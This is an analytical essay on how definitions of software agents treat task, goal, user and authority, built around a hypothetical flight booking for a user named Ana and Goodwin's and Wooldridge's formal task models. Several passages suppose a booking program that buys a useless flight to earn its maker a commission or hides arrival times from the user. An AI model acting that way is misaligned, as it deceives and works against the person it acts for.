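# Task, goal and "on behalf of" in the definition of software agents

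## What the definitions say and what they leave open

A software agent is usually defined as a computer program that carries out tasks on behalf of a user. Standard examples are programs that sort someone's mail, search the internet for an answer or arrange a trip. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an early survey of the field, reports that mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. Interest then grew fast, and the consultancy Ovum predicted an industry worth about 3.5 billion dollars by 2000. In one of the survey's opening scenarios, a digital assistant notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper, looks into travel unprompted, and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The survey also cites the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who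 build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses everyone else in AI.

Any definition of an agent relies on a notion of its environment, which is everything the program senses and acts on, and the rules by which those things change. A thermostat's environment is the room, a mail filter's is the mailbox, and a flight-booking program's is the airlines' reservation systems. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, roughly separates the two by treating whatever existed before the agent was built as the environment and whatever the builder added as the agent. What counts as the environment affects which programs count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*,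 object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent.

The word "agent" also has two senses, which Franklin and Graesser separate: one who acts or can act, and "one who acts in place of another with permission". A cat stalking a bird is an agent only in the first sense, while an estate agent selling a client's house is an agent in the second. The phrase "on behalf of a user" belongs to the second sense, but most well-known definitions of software agents describe the first.

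### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose Ana types into a booking program, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for Friday, under 300 euros." She wants to be at a dinner there at 19:00 that day but doesn't mention it. The program finds three flights.

| Flight | Price | Times | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 euros | arrives Friday 09:00 | in Lisbon ten hours before the dinner |
| B | 240 euros | arrives Friday 16:00 | in Lisbon three hours before the dinner |
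| C | 290 euros | leaves Friday 22:00, arrives Saturday 01:00 | misses the dinner |

The company that made the program earns 15 euros if C is the flight it sells.

All three flights fit Ana's request. "For Friday" can include a flight that leaves at ten on Friday night, and 290 is less than 300. But C is useless to her, because the dinner starts three hours before it takes off. Most people would say that a program that bought C had failed Ana, though it is harder to say which part of "carries out tasks on behalf of a user" it had not done.

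Her sentence sets a task. A task is what is to be done, and it needs at least an environment, some possible starting conditions and a way of judging the result. In Ana's case these are the reservation systems, the seats on sale when she sends the request, and the check "Lisbon, Friday, under 300 euros". Ana is the user, the person for whom the program is supposed to act (a lawyer would call her the principal). The user's goal is to be at the dinner, which the task as she stated it doesn't capture. The agent's goal is whatever the program's behaviour is directed at, perhaps the cheapest seat, the first seat that passes the check, or the 15 euros. Ana delegates when she sends the request and turns to other things, since she then relies on the program for the result. She also gives it some authority, meaning permission to buy in her place. That permission presumably stops at 300 euros, but it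 is unclear whether it covers a ticket that lands on Saturday.

### Four words in the definitions of the 1990s

Goodwin defines an agent by its task, as an entity "created to perform some task or set of tasks", and defines its other properties in terms of that task. An agent is successful to the extent that it carries out the specified task in its environment. It is capable if it has the effectors the task requires, and perceptive if it can pick out the features of the world that would let it use those effectors to do the task. Unlike most of his contemporaries, Goodwin also defines a task formally, in terms of the histories that count as carrying it out.

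His definition includes the task but not the person whose task it is. The words "specified" and "created" imply a specifier and a creator, who are different people in Ana's case. A program that buys flight C is fully successful whether the specified task is Ana's sentence or the maker's instruction to sell C wherever it fits the request. The framework can express the task that Ana should have set (arrive in Lisbon by 19:00 on Friday), but it provides no way to identify that task as the right one.

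Definitions differ in how they treat goals. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents in 1995 as systems that sense and act in a complex, dynamic environment and thereby "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Franklin and Graesser quote her definition along with several others. Maes uses goals and tasks interchangeably and ties both to the designer. A booking program that a company designs to earn commissions therefore meets her definition, and every sale that earns a commission realizes a goal for which the company designed it.

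In 1994 David Smith, Allen Cypher and James Spohrer, the Apple researchers behind KidSim, described an agent as a persistent software entity "dedicated to a specific purpose". They wrote that agents have "their own ideas about how to accomplish tasks, their own agendas", so the goal now belongs to the program. Franklin and Graesser use the same possessive in their definition, where an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". They explain that an animal's agenda comes from evolved drives, while a software agent's consists of goals that some other agent has designed in. For software, "its own" then means little more than that the program contains the goals, which still come from a designer.

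None of these definitions has a user in it. Wooldridge and Jennings come a little closer with what they call the weak notion of agency, a list of four properties:

- autonomy: the system runs without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
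- pro-activeness: it shows goal-directed behaviour and takes the initiative.

The list mentions the user under reactivity, in parentheses, as one possible part of the agent's environment, along with the physical world and the internet. On this account, Ana is something the booking program perceives and responds to. The list doesn't include acting on a user's behalf, although the same article describes prototypes that filter and fetch information on behalf of their users.

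The article does include benevolence among some further attributes that people "sometimes" discuss. Wooldridge and Jennings take the notion from a 1985 paper by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth. It is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each will always try to do what others ask of it. Benevolence doesn't supply the missing piece, because it wouldn't save Ana's dinner. She asked for a flight on Friday under 300 euros, and an agent that books C has done what she asked.

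In IBM's white paper on its agent strategy, again as Franklin and Graesser quote it, intelligent agents are programs that perform operations "on behalf of a user or another program". They have "some degree of independence" and draw on "some knowledge or representation of the user's goals or desires". This definition contains more of what "on behalf of" seems to require than the earlier ones do, because it is the only one so far that includes what the user wants.

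IBM's definition requires a program to employ some knowledge or representation of the user's goals, but not to use it in the user's favour. A program that stores only "Lisbon, Friday, under 300" about Ana has some representation of what she wants, and it can employ that representation and still buy C. Another program might work out from her calendar that she has a dinner to get to, and use that knowledge to hide the arrival time until she has paid. It would also meet IBM's requirement. Perhaps "on behalf of" is supposed to mean that the program must act in the user's favour, but then the definition depends on a phrase that nobody has explained.

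Authority is the rarest of the four words. Franklin and Graesser read IBM's agent as one acting for another "with authority granted by the other". That is a natural reading, but the sentence they quote from the white paper contains nothing about granting authority. In ordinary English, a person can act on someone's behalf without permission, as a neighbour does by taking in a parcel unasked. In a magazine article, *Intelligent Software*, Maes predicted that some agents might have "the authority to perform transactions", such as online shopping, or to represent people in their absence. She treats authority there as something only certain agents will have, and her definition of an agent doesn't include it.

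Croft (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents*, a short set of definitions by an engineer at Analytic Services, starts from the second sense. He defines an agent as "one that is authorized to act for another" and gives it three characteristics. Delegacy is discretionary authority to act autonomously for the client, including making decisions, committing resources and performing tasks. Competency is the ability to work effectively in the environment. Amenability is the ability to adapt "in responsive pursuit of the goals of the client". His human examples are booking agents, sales agents and politicians. A sales agent usually acts for the seller, and Ana's difficulty is that she may have been talking to a sales agent when she thought she had a booking agent.

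Croft's account contains all four words, and it would rule out buying C if the dinner counts among the client's goals. He even allows that an intelligent agent might infer what a client wants when the client cannot express it. But his account of authority is circular, because he explains being authorized by delegacy and delegacy by authority. For software agents, he writes that delegacy "centers on persistence", meaning that the program stays resident in the background after launch. A mail filter that runs all night is persistent whether or not anybody has allowed it to delete messages, so Croft has replaced permission with a property of agents in the first sense.

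### The payroll program

Franklin and Graesser deliberately leave permission out of their definition. They reason that anyone who acts in place of another must also act, so the second sense of "agent" requires the first, and it makes sense to define the first and add restrictions later. They collect examples (humans, most animals, a mobile robot called Herbert, programs that live in operating systems and networks, artificial creatures on a screen) and ask what these share. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in a way that can affect what it senses later.

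Franklin and Graesser mean their definition to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, and their recurring example of an ordinary program is one that calculates a company's payroll. They test other people's definitions on it. They can't tell whether Maes's "complex, dynamic environment" excludes it. They ask whether IBM's "some degree of independence" could include it, and whether it would matter if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. They also ask whether it would count as an agent for Wooldridge and Jennings if it had a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language.

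By Franklin and Graesser's definition, a payroll program is not an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also doesn't act over time, since it runs once and then stops until something calls it again. A spell checker that a writer calls up from inside a word processor is typically not an agent either, but one that corrects text as the writer types might well be. Both correct spelling, so Franklin and Graesser conclude that the task doesn't define the agent, although one can specify a task that only an agent could fulfil.

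The test sorts clear cases reasonably well but is weaker at the edges than it looks. A payroll program that keeps running totals for the tax year reads in April what it wrote in March, so its output does affect its later input, an exception that the word "normally" has to cover. The only other reason to exclude the program is its coma between runs, and a program that wakes itself on the 25th of each month has at least a partial answer to that. Franklin and Graesser raised this variant against IBM's definition but don't consider it when they test their own. They do say beforehand that their definition must fail around the edges, and they accept that a thermostat and a bacterium pass. They also quote with approval Russell and Norvig's view that the notion of an agent is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

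The argument for setting aside the second sense of "agent" has a more serious difficulty. Whoever acts in place of another does act, in the everyday meaning of the word, but the definition that Franklin and Graesser go on to give requires much more than acting. A payroll program pays wages in the employer's place and with the employer's permission, yet it fails their test. Ana's booking program, if it buys one ticket and stops, fails for the same two reasons. By contrast, the paper's classification of software agents includes computer viruses, which have no user at all. So agents in the second sense aren't a subclass of autonomous agents, as mobile agents and learning agents are, because some of them don't meet the definition.

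One could object that a payroll program was never an agent in the second sense, because it is a tool and the employer pays the wages. That may well be right, but then we need to define the boundary between a tool and a representative, and persistence and feedback don't seem to do that. Continuing to run after the purchase, for example, doesn't make a booking program Ana's representative.

### From "design objectives" to "delegated objectives"

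Many students learn Michael Wooldridge's definition, whose wording changed over the years. His 1999 textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, called an agent a computer system situated in some environment and capable of autonomous action there "in order to meet its design objectives". Payroll is again an example, here of work for which people are happy to have computers as obedient, literal, unimaginative servants. Agents are for cases where the system must decide for itself what to do.

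Commenting on the definition, Wooldridge admits that he hasn't defined autonomy, which he finds hard to define precisely. He makes no such remark about "design objectives". He comes closest to explaining them a few pages later, when he discusses ordinary procedures in languages such as Pascal and C and treats a procedure's goal as what the programmer means it to achieve. If design objectives are the same kind of thing, they belong to whoever wrote the program, which in the Lisbon example is the company with 15 euros at stake.

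An early set of slides for Wooldridge's later textbook, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, keeps "design objectives" in the definition. Further on, the slides state that "we build agents in order to carry out tasks for us", and that we must specify the task but would like to avoid explaining how to do it. They then cover formal ways of specifying tasks. They don't say whether "us" means the people who build agents or the people who use them, who are seldom the same when a company sells booking programs.

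The wording changes in the slides for the second edition of the book. The first chapter's slides, *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, describe an agent as capable of independent action "on behalf of its user or owner", but in the bracketed explanation the agent still works out how to satisfy "design objectives". In the second chapter's slides, *Intelligent Agents*, the system acts "in order to achieve its delegated goals". The exact phrase "delegated objectives" appears as a quotation in the *Intelligent Agents* slides from the course by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013). In the opening lecture of the same course, Wooldridge and colleagues still define an agent by its design objectives, so a student would have met both versions within two lectures.

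A second line changed along with the first. In the early slides, agents differ from older styles of programming because people supply only "a very abstract specification of the system" and leave the rest to its control mechanism. In the later slides, people supply "a high-level description of the delegated goal" instead.

This change of wording matters because a maker can set a design objective alone, while a delegated objective needs somebody to delegate it. That brings the user into the definition, or at least allows her to be included. Ana delegated only the booking of a flight, so a program that picks C to earn the 15 euro commission is pursuing an objective she never gave it.

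The new word still leaves questions open, first because of the phrase "user or owner." If the booking program runs on the company's machines, Ana is the user and the company is the owner. A program that sells C then satisfies the definition because it acts on behalf of the company.

It is also unclear what exactly is delegated. The slides refer to delegated goals, delegated objectives and "the tasks that we delegate", without indicating that these might differ. They do differ in Ana's case. If the task she delegated is what her sentence says, Flight C accomplishes it but defeats the goal behind it.

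Wooldridge used a thermostat in 1999 as an example of a simple agent. In the later slides, the thermostat has the same two actions, heat on and heat off, but now it also has a "delegated goal" to maintain the room temperature. The slides don't specify who delegated the goal, which could be the householder who turned the dial or the manufacturer who decided what the dial should do. If a thermostat can have a goal delegated to it without changing in any way, the word "delegated" doesn't yet distinguish a special kind of relation between an agent and a user.

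The later slides also keep an old contrast between agents and the objects of object-oriented programming. An object must carry out a method whenever another object calls it, whereas an agent decides for itself whether to perform an action that another agent requests. This freedom to refuse seems to conflict with delegated objectives. Presumably the agent may refuse its peers but must still obey its user, as a lawyer may refuse the other side's requests but not the client's instructions. That would be sensible, but it would require a rule for distinguishing the user from everyone else who sends the program messages, and the definition doesn't give one.

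### Current reference definitions, and a comparison

A newcomer may still find the older wording first. *Intelligent agent*, a page from the engineering association and standards publisher IEEE, describes a computational system capable of flexible, autonomous action "to achieve design objectives". The page credits this definition to Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 work. The four properties it lists do come from their article, but the phrase about design objectives isn't in their list and matches Wooldridge's 1999 chapter instead. The definition doesn't mention delegation, and it mentions humans only as parties the agent interacts with.

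CIPedia's *Software Agent*, an entry in an online glossary for people who protect critical infrastructure, describes the user better but the task less well. It gives three definitions, two from European research projects and one from elsewhere. In the CIPRNet project's definition, an agent "works toward goals (as opposed to discrete tasks)" in a dynamic environment and on behalf of another. The DIESIS project's definition adds that the other may be human or computational, that the agent works without continuous supervision, and that it transforms goals into "action tasks". In the third definition, an agent tries to meet objectives or complete tasks.

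Goodwin's agent exists to perform tasks, while CIPRNet's is an agent because it does something other than perform discrete tasks. The two definitions might be reconcilable, because a task in the DIESIS wording seems to be a step that the agent sets itself on the way to a goal, whereas for Goodwin it is what the agent is given at the outset. In the Lisbon example, a program that fits the project definitions would then work towards the dinner and treat buying a ticket as one step. This reading is attractive, but CIPedia does not explain how a goal differs from a task or what "on behalf of another" involves.

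The comparison below is based on the wording of each definition and its accompanying explanation. For Maes, KidSim and IBM, it uses the wording that Franklin and Graesser quote.

| Definition | Task | Goal | User | Authority | Which of these it defines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin | "some task or set of tasks" | no | no | no | task, formally |
| KidSim | "tasks" | "specific purpose", "own agendas" | no | no | none |
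| Maes | "goals or tasks" | "goals or tasks" | no | no | none |
| IBM | "operations" | "the user's goals or desires" | yes, a person or a program | no | none |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | no | "goal-directed behaviour" | only as part of the environment | no | none |
| Franklin and Graesser | no | "its own agenda" | no | only in the sense they set aside | goal, in part: drives, or goals that another agent designed in |
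| Croft | "tasks" | "the goals of the client" | yes, the client | yes | authority, in a circle |
| Wooldridge, 1999 | no | "design objectives" | no | no | goal, for ordinary procedures only |
| Wooldridge and colleagues | no | "delegated objectives" | implied by "delegated" | no | neither the objectives nor the delegation |
| CIPedia, CIPRNet version | only as a contrast to goals | "goals" | yes, "another" | no | none |
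| IEEE | no | "design objectives" | no | no | none |

Nearly every definition in the table allows flight C. It accomplishes a specified task, and it can serve a design objective or the program's own agenda. Whether it meets "delegated objectives" depends on whether Ana delegated the request as she worded it or what she wanted for her evening. IBM's definition and Croft's are the most likely to exclude flight C, because only they refer to what the user wants. Neither offers a way to find that out when she doesn't say it. Only Goodwin's row has a full definition in the last column, and it defines the task, which flight C fulfils.

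## Tasks as sets of acceptable histories

Goodwin wrote his definitions in Z, a notation that software engineers use to specify programs. He wanted to give exact meanings to words like "capable" and "reactive", which agent builders used loosely, so that builders could compare two agents on the same task. To do that, he had to define the task as well as the agent. His definition of a task is fairly short in ordinary mathematical notation.

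### The three parts of a task

An external state describes the world and the agent's body at one instant. For a robot, the body includes the number and position of its arms. For Ana's booking program, it might be little more than what is on the screen. Let X be the set of external states possible in a given environment. The environment has a rule, next(x, i), that gives the state following x when the agent's effectors exert the influence i on the world. Time runs in steps, which can be as short as one likes. A history is a finite sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each state after the first is next(x, i), where x is the previous state and i is some influence.

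The rule is deterministic, although the world may not be. To handle chance, Goodwin imagines an oracle who, at the beginning of time, writes down how every chance event will turn out. This list is a hidden part of the starting state. If an airline might cancel its Friday flight, there are two starting states that look identical, one for each outcome.

A task has an environment, a set S of external states in which the agent may have to start, and a method of evaluation. In the simplest case, which Goodwin calls a binary task, the evaluation is a set D of desired histories, containing every way of accomplishing the task. Every history in D must be possible in the environment and must begin in S. If two histories differ only in their hidden parts, D must contain both or neither, because an observer could not tell them apart. D is often infinite, and Goodwin offers it as a way of thinking about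 tasks and does not suggest that programs should store it.

For Ana's request, S contains the states the reservation systems might be in when she sends it. D contains the histories that end with her holding one ticket to Lisbon, for Friday, at under 300 euros. The task she should have set has the same environment and starting states but a smaller set of desired histories, those that end with her holding a ticket for a flight due in Lisbon by 19:00 on Friday. Buying flight C completes a history in D but not in the smaller set.

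### Successful, capable and perceptive

An agent consists of a mechanism, a controller and an initial memory. The mechanism has sensors, which turn the external state into a signal, and effectors, which turn the controller's commands into influences on the world. The controller uses the latest signal and the contents of memory to produce a command and an updated memory. Goodwin suggests that readers imagine themselves inside the agent at a control panel, where they can learn about the world only from the lights and affect it only by pressing the buttons.

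Once the starting state x is fixed, an agent a and its environment produce exactly one endless history, h(a, x). The three main properties follow from it:

- a is successful if, for every x in S, some initial stretch of h(a, x) belongs to D;
- a is capable if some successful agent for the same task has the same effectors;
- a is perceptive if some successful agent for the same task has the same effectors and the same sensors.

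Every successful agent is therefore perceptive, and every perceptive agent is capable. Four versions of the booking program show the differences.

| Program | Capable | Perceptive | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds and reads every fare but cannot pay | no | no | no |
| can pay but cannot read fares | yes | no | no |
| can pay and read fares, but buys the first Friday seat on the list | yes | yes | no |
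| can pay and read fares, and buys the first seat that fits the request | yes | yes | yes |

The first program lacks a command that leads to a payment, so no improvement to its sensors or its controller would get Ana a ticket. It isn't perceptive either, even though it reads every fare correctly. Goodwin ties perceptiveness to the effectors because what an agent needs to sense depends on what it can do. A large tank crossing a field can ignore the bushes, while a small robot that might get tangled in them has to see them. He adds that robot designers usually choose the effectors first and then select sensors to suit them.

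The second program is capable because another program with the same means of payment could succeed. Whether it is perceptive depends on S. If every Friday seat always costs less than 300 euros, a program that can't read fares can succeed by buying any of them, so it is perceptive for that task. The "no" in the table assumes that some starting states include expensive seats and that no fixed order works in all of them.

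Success is a demanding standard because it must hold for every state in S. Suppose S includes a Friday on which the airlines have sold every seat. D then contains no history that starts in that state, so no program is successful, and therefore none is capable or perceptive. The task's writer has to remove that state from S or add to D the histories in which the program reports that it found nothing. Ana's sentence does neither, and very few people's requests would.

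Goodwin also defines "reactive" and "reflexive", two terms people often confuse. For a binary task, a reactive agent is a successful one, since it must have responded quickly enough to achieve the task. A reflexive agent's behaviour needs no memory. A program that compares fares across several web pages isn't reflexive, because it has to remember the first page while it reads the second.

### Better and worse ways to succeed

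A binary task treats a 180-euro ticket and a 290-euro ticket as equally good. Goodwin's first refinement replaces D with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history. One agent is then at least as successful as another if it scores at least as high from every starting state. This gives only a partial ranking, because each of two agents may do better than the other from some states. His second refinement assigns a probability to each starting state, and an agent's expected success is its average score weighted by those probabilities. Since the oracle's list is part of the starting state, these probabilities cover both the agent's circumstances and all later chance events.

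Suppose a trip is worth 500 minus the fare if Ana lands before the dinner, and nothing otherwise. There are two possible starting states, and each program can place one order.

| Seats on sale | Probability | Score for ordering A | Score for ordering B | Score for ordering C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 180, B at 240, C at 290 | 0.8 | 320 | 260 | 0 |
| A sold out, B at 240, C at 150 | 0.2 | 0 | 260 | 0 |

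A program that always buys the cheapest seat gets flight A in the first state and flight C in the second, for an expected score of 0.8 × 320 = 256. A program that can't read the listings and always orders flight B scores 260, so its expected success is slightly higher. Neither program dominates the other, because the one that buys the cheapest seat does better in the first state and worse in the second.

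Goodwin defines expected capability as the best expected score of any agent with the same effectors, and expected perceptiveness as the best expected score of any agent with the same effectors and sensors. Here, the ideal program orders A when it is available and B otherwise, which scores 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 260 = 308. Both programs therefore have an expected capability of 308. The bargain hunter's expected perceptiveness is also 308, because fares are enough to tell the two states apart, so it loses 52 points because of its controller. The other program's expected perceptiveness is only 260. It achieves that score, so it loses 48 points because of its sensors.

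### Classes of task

The same definitions can also be used to classify tasks by what any agent could do about them. A task's class depends on which agents are considered possible. For instance, fetching rocks from the moon is achievable only if the possible agents include autonomous rockets. The examples in the third column are Goodwin's.

| Class | Condition | Example | Version for Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
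| Inconsistent | from some state in S, there is no desired history | be in two places at once | buy a Friday seat, where S includes a sold-out Friday |
| Consistent but not achievable | every state in S has a desired history, but no single agent succeeds from all of them | recover a crashed plane's flight recorder from land or sea, with only walking robots and submarines available | buy a seat that may be on sale only online or only by telephone, with no program that can use both |
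| Achievable | some possible agent is successful | the same recovery, once walking submarines are possible | buy a seat that fits the request, where one is always on sale online |
| Independent | from each state in S, either every agent succeeds or none does | make a particular star explode at a particular time | have clear skies over Lisbon on Friday |
| Inevitable | independent and achievable | get the sun to rise tomorrow | have Friday come |
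| Achieved by default | achievable and not independent, and an agent that does nothing succeeds | water the lawn while it is raining | keep a seat that Ana has already booked |

"Doing nothing" needs a careful definition, since people who do nothing still breathe and grow hair. Goodwin designates one command as the null command, and each mechanism can respond to it differently. A task counts as achieved by default only if an agent could make it fail, for instance by keeping rain off the lawn with a very large umbrella.

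Under Goodwin's definition, every agent succeeds at an inevitable task. A payroll program succeeds at getting the sun to rise, although nobody would say that it carried out that task. Carrying out a task ordinarily implies contributing something to the result, which his definition doesn't require. Goodwin could exclude such cases by limiting success to tasks that aren't independent, but he uses these classes of task only for description.

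### Tasks without an end

Goodwin warns that tasks without a deadline need care. If the task is to put block A on block B at some time, an agent that does nothing never does anything wrong, because it might still finish later. He compares this with the difference between a program that never gives a wrong answer and one that also always stops with an answer. His notion of success corresponds to the second, so an agent that never moves the block is unsuccessful. But no observer will ever see it fail, and he notes that whether an agent will eventually achieve such a goal is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle every case. A deadline such as "by 5:00 pm today" removes the difficulty.

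He doesn't raise a corresponding problem for maintenance tasks. One of his examples is a thermostat that has to keep a room between 20 and 22 degrees, a task he represents by the histories in which the temperature stays within those limits. If the room starts at 21 degrees, the stretch containing only the first state is already such a history. Success requires only that some initial stretch belong to D, so every agent succeeds immediately, including one with a broken heater whose room is freezing an hour later.

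Requiring the histories in D to last until midnight solves the problem for tonight. But no choice of D works for a task with no end. An agent that keeps the room within the limits forever counts as successful only if D contains some initial stretch of its history, say the first thousand hours. A second agent may behave identically for those thousand hours and then let the room freeze. Its history begins with the same stretch, so it also counts as successful.

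The rule also affects ordinary errands. A booking program that buys flight A for Ana and cancels it a minute later has still succeeded, because the history up to the moment of purchase is in D. To exclude this, her task would have to specify that she still holds the ticket on Friday. Requiring every initial stretch to be in D would suit the thermostat, but no program could then succeed at booking a flight, since Ana has no ticket in the first state. A better solution is to evaluate the endless history as a whole. Goodwin's general definition of a task leaves the method of evaluation open, so he could have added this one, although he would also have had to change his definition of success. Similarly, he defines utility functions for finite histories and then applies them to an agent's endless history without specifying when to take the score.

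### Wooldridge's task environments

Wooldridge's model has a similar structure but defines success over runs that have ended. Payne (2013) presents it in *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, the slides that also define an agent by its "delegated objectives". An environment Env consists of a finite set E of states, an initial state e₀ and a function τ that gives the possible next states after any sequence of states and actions. A run is a sequence e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, … of alternating states and agent actions. An agent is a function that takes the run so far and returns the next action. A predicate Ψ assigns 1 to each run on which the agent has succeeded and 0 to every other run. The pair (Env, Ψ) is called a task environment.

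Goodwin's histories contain only external states, while runs also contain actions, so Ψ can depend on how the agent got its result even when the method left no trace. For example, it can fail any run in which the booking program looked at Ana's private mail. But Wooldridge's basic model doesn't divide an agent into sensors, effectors and controller, so it has no counterpart to "capable" or "perceptive".

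τ introduces chance into Wooldridge's model, so one agent may have many possible runs. Payne gives two standards of success. The first, which Payne calls a bit pessimistic, requires Ψ to hold on every run. The second, which Payne calls more optimistic, requires Ψ to hold on at least one. A third possibility is to measure success by the total probability of the runs on which Ψ holds. If flight A is sold out one time in five, a program that always orders A fails by the first standard, passes by the second and has a 0.8 probability of success.

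Two kinds of task get special attention. An achievement task is a set G of good states, and the agent must be guaranteed to reach at least one. A maintenance task is a set B of bad states, and the agent must be guaranteed to avoid them all. Payne compares both to games against the environment. Ana's request combines the two, since the program must reach a state where she has a ticket and avoid any state where it has spent 300 euros or more.

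Because Ψ judges whole runs, a program that buys a ticket and then cancels it can fail. The model works less well for tasks that never end, because Payne assumes that an agent's set of runs contains only those that have ended. If this assumption is taken literally, a thermostat that runs forever has no runs. It then succeeds at every task by the first standard, because it has no run on which Ψ is 0, but it succeeds at none by the second.

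### Deciding whether a successful agent exists

Once a task is written in this form, we can ask whether any agent could succeed at it. Wooldridge (2000), in *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, calls this the agent design problem, and it is close to asking whether a task is achievable in Goodwin's sense. Wooldridge showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for both achievement tasks and maintenance tasks. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time, and nobody knows a fast general method for them.

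*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) states the exact assumptions on which the result depends. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The problem includes a complete description of τ, given as a program that quickly checks whether a given state can follow a given run. The environment may be non-deterministic, and it may depend on its history, as when a website raises a fare each time the booking program checks it. The agent observes every state in full and remembers everything. Finally, a run counts only if it contains no more actions than the number of states multiplied by the number of available actions, which is 1,000 for an environment with 100 states and 10 actions.

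Under these assumptions, an achievement task has a solution if some agent reaches a state in G on every such run, and a maintenance task has one if some agent never enters B. Deciding whether a solution exists is equally hard for both kinds of task. It becomes easier when the environment is more predictable. If the environment is deterministic but depends on history, the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems either, but a proposed answer can be checked quickly. If the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action, the problem is in P, so a reasonably fast method exists.

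Laurence and colleagues also consider agents with less memory, because a successful agent that remembers everything may need an enormous program. A reactive agent, in their sense, chooses its action from the current state alone. (This is closer to Goodwin's "reflexive" than to his "reactive".) Its program is a table with one action for each state, which takes about 330 bits for 100 states and 10 actions. An agent that looks at the last two pairs of states and actions may need a table of around 3.3 million bits.

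| Environment | Agent remembers everything | Agent remembers only the last k steps |
|---|---|---|
| history-dependent, non-deterministic | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| history-dependent, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every reply, and most computer scientists believe that it lies strictly between NP and PSPACE. To prove the result, Laurence and colleagues translate a logical puzzle into an achievement task. The agent sets one group of variables to true or false, the environment sets another group, and the run reaches the goal only if a given formula is true. A reactive agent has one fixed choice for each of its variables, so it succeeds only if those choices work whatever the environment does. An agent with full memory could adapt each choice to the replies so far, so it may succeed where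 every reactive agent fails, but it is harder to find.

The difficulty of these problems depends on the limit on the length of runs. *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (Stewart, 2003) classifies the problems by their numbers of states and actions, and then classifies them again with longer runs. The first set ranges from P-complete to PSPACE-complete, while the problems with longer runs range from DEXPTIME-complete to NEXPSPACE-complete, so solving them can take exponentially more time or memory.

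With no limit, there is no general method. An environment could execute one step of a computer program each time the agent acts, and enter a special state if the program halts. An agent that has to reach that state succeeds exactly when the program halts, and one that has to avoid it succeeds exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

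All these results concern worst cases in completely described environments, and nobody has such a description of the airlines' reservation systems. They do show that most of the work can remain after a task is stated precisely. A company might have an exact specification of Ana's trip but no practical way to find out whether any program could be guaranteed to arrange it.

### Only behaviour counts

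Goodwin judges agents by their observable behaviour alone, a policy he takes from behavioural psychologists. This avoids arguments about what a program believes or intends, but it limits what can be a task. "Go outside and see if it is raining" doesn't qualify, because an observer who watches the agent get wet still can't tell whether it has noticed the rain. Goodwin replaces it with "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining".

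The replacement works well for rain but less well for acting on someone's behalf. One booking program might order flight C because it comes first on the list, while another orders it for the commission. If both produce the same history, they either both succeed or both fail at any task in Goodwin's sense. Payne calls two agents "behaviorally equivalent" in an environment if they have the same set of runs there. Someone who cares only about getting to Lisbon may not mind the difference, but people usually want to know whether a representative was working for them or merely happened to produce what they wanted.

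If S includes enough different starting states, the program that seeks the commission will at some point buy C when a better flight is at the top of the list. A defender of the framework could therefore reply that motives show up in behaviour sooner or later. That is a good reason to test agents on many cases, and success does require the right result from every state in S. But such testing detects the motive only if D excludes the purchase of C, and D for Ana's request doesn't.

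Permission is easier to handle than motive, at least when somebody grants it openly. If Ana clicks a button that allows purchases, the click is part of the history, and D can require that it come before any payment. Her unspoken plan to attend a dinner does not appear in the history.

### What joins an agent to its task

The most serious gap in Goodwin's definitions is that no condition relates the agent to the task. A definition in Z typically lists components above a line and the conditions they must satisfy below it. Goodwin's definition of an agent requires the effectors to accept every command that the controller can issue, and the controller to accept every signal that the sensors can produce. His definition of an agent system lists an agent and a task but no conditions.

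Any agent can therefore be paired with any task. A payroll program and Ana's request form an agent system, though an unsuccessful one. A chess program that always loses forms a successful system when paired with the task of losing. Ana's booking program forms one system with her request, another with the dinner and a third with the company's wish to sell C, and nothing in the framework identifies one of these three tasks as the program's own. Goodwin's simple deliberative agents come closest to being linked to a particular task, because they carry a task description in memory that has to match the task of the system, but this doesn't show who gave them the task.

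This freedom is useful to Goodwin because, to compare two agents, he has to hold the task fixed and swap one agent for the other. A rule that tied each agent to a single task would make that harder. But the freedom also means that the words "created to perform" in his definition of an agent have no counterpart in the formal part of the paper. An agent's creation comes before the first state of any history, and its only trace is the agent's initial memory, which holds whatever knowledge the designer put there.

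The agent design problem does not fill the gap, because the search for an agent takes place outside the model. If someone searches for an agent that succeeds in a particular task environment and builds the one they find, it is natural to say that they created it to perform that task. But the search produces a function from runs to actions, and the same function succeeds in countless other task environments that nobody had in mind. Wooldridge's model lets any agent be paired with any Ψ, just as Goodwin's lets any agent be paired with any task.

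Neither model has a symbol for the user, so Ana is part of the environment, along with the airlines. Whoever writes the task chooses whether to mention her. In one version, D contains the histories in which the program makes the purchase requested in the message from Ana's account. An equally good version could refer to messages from the company instead.

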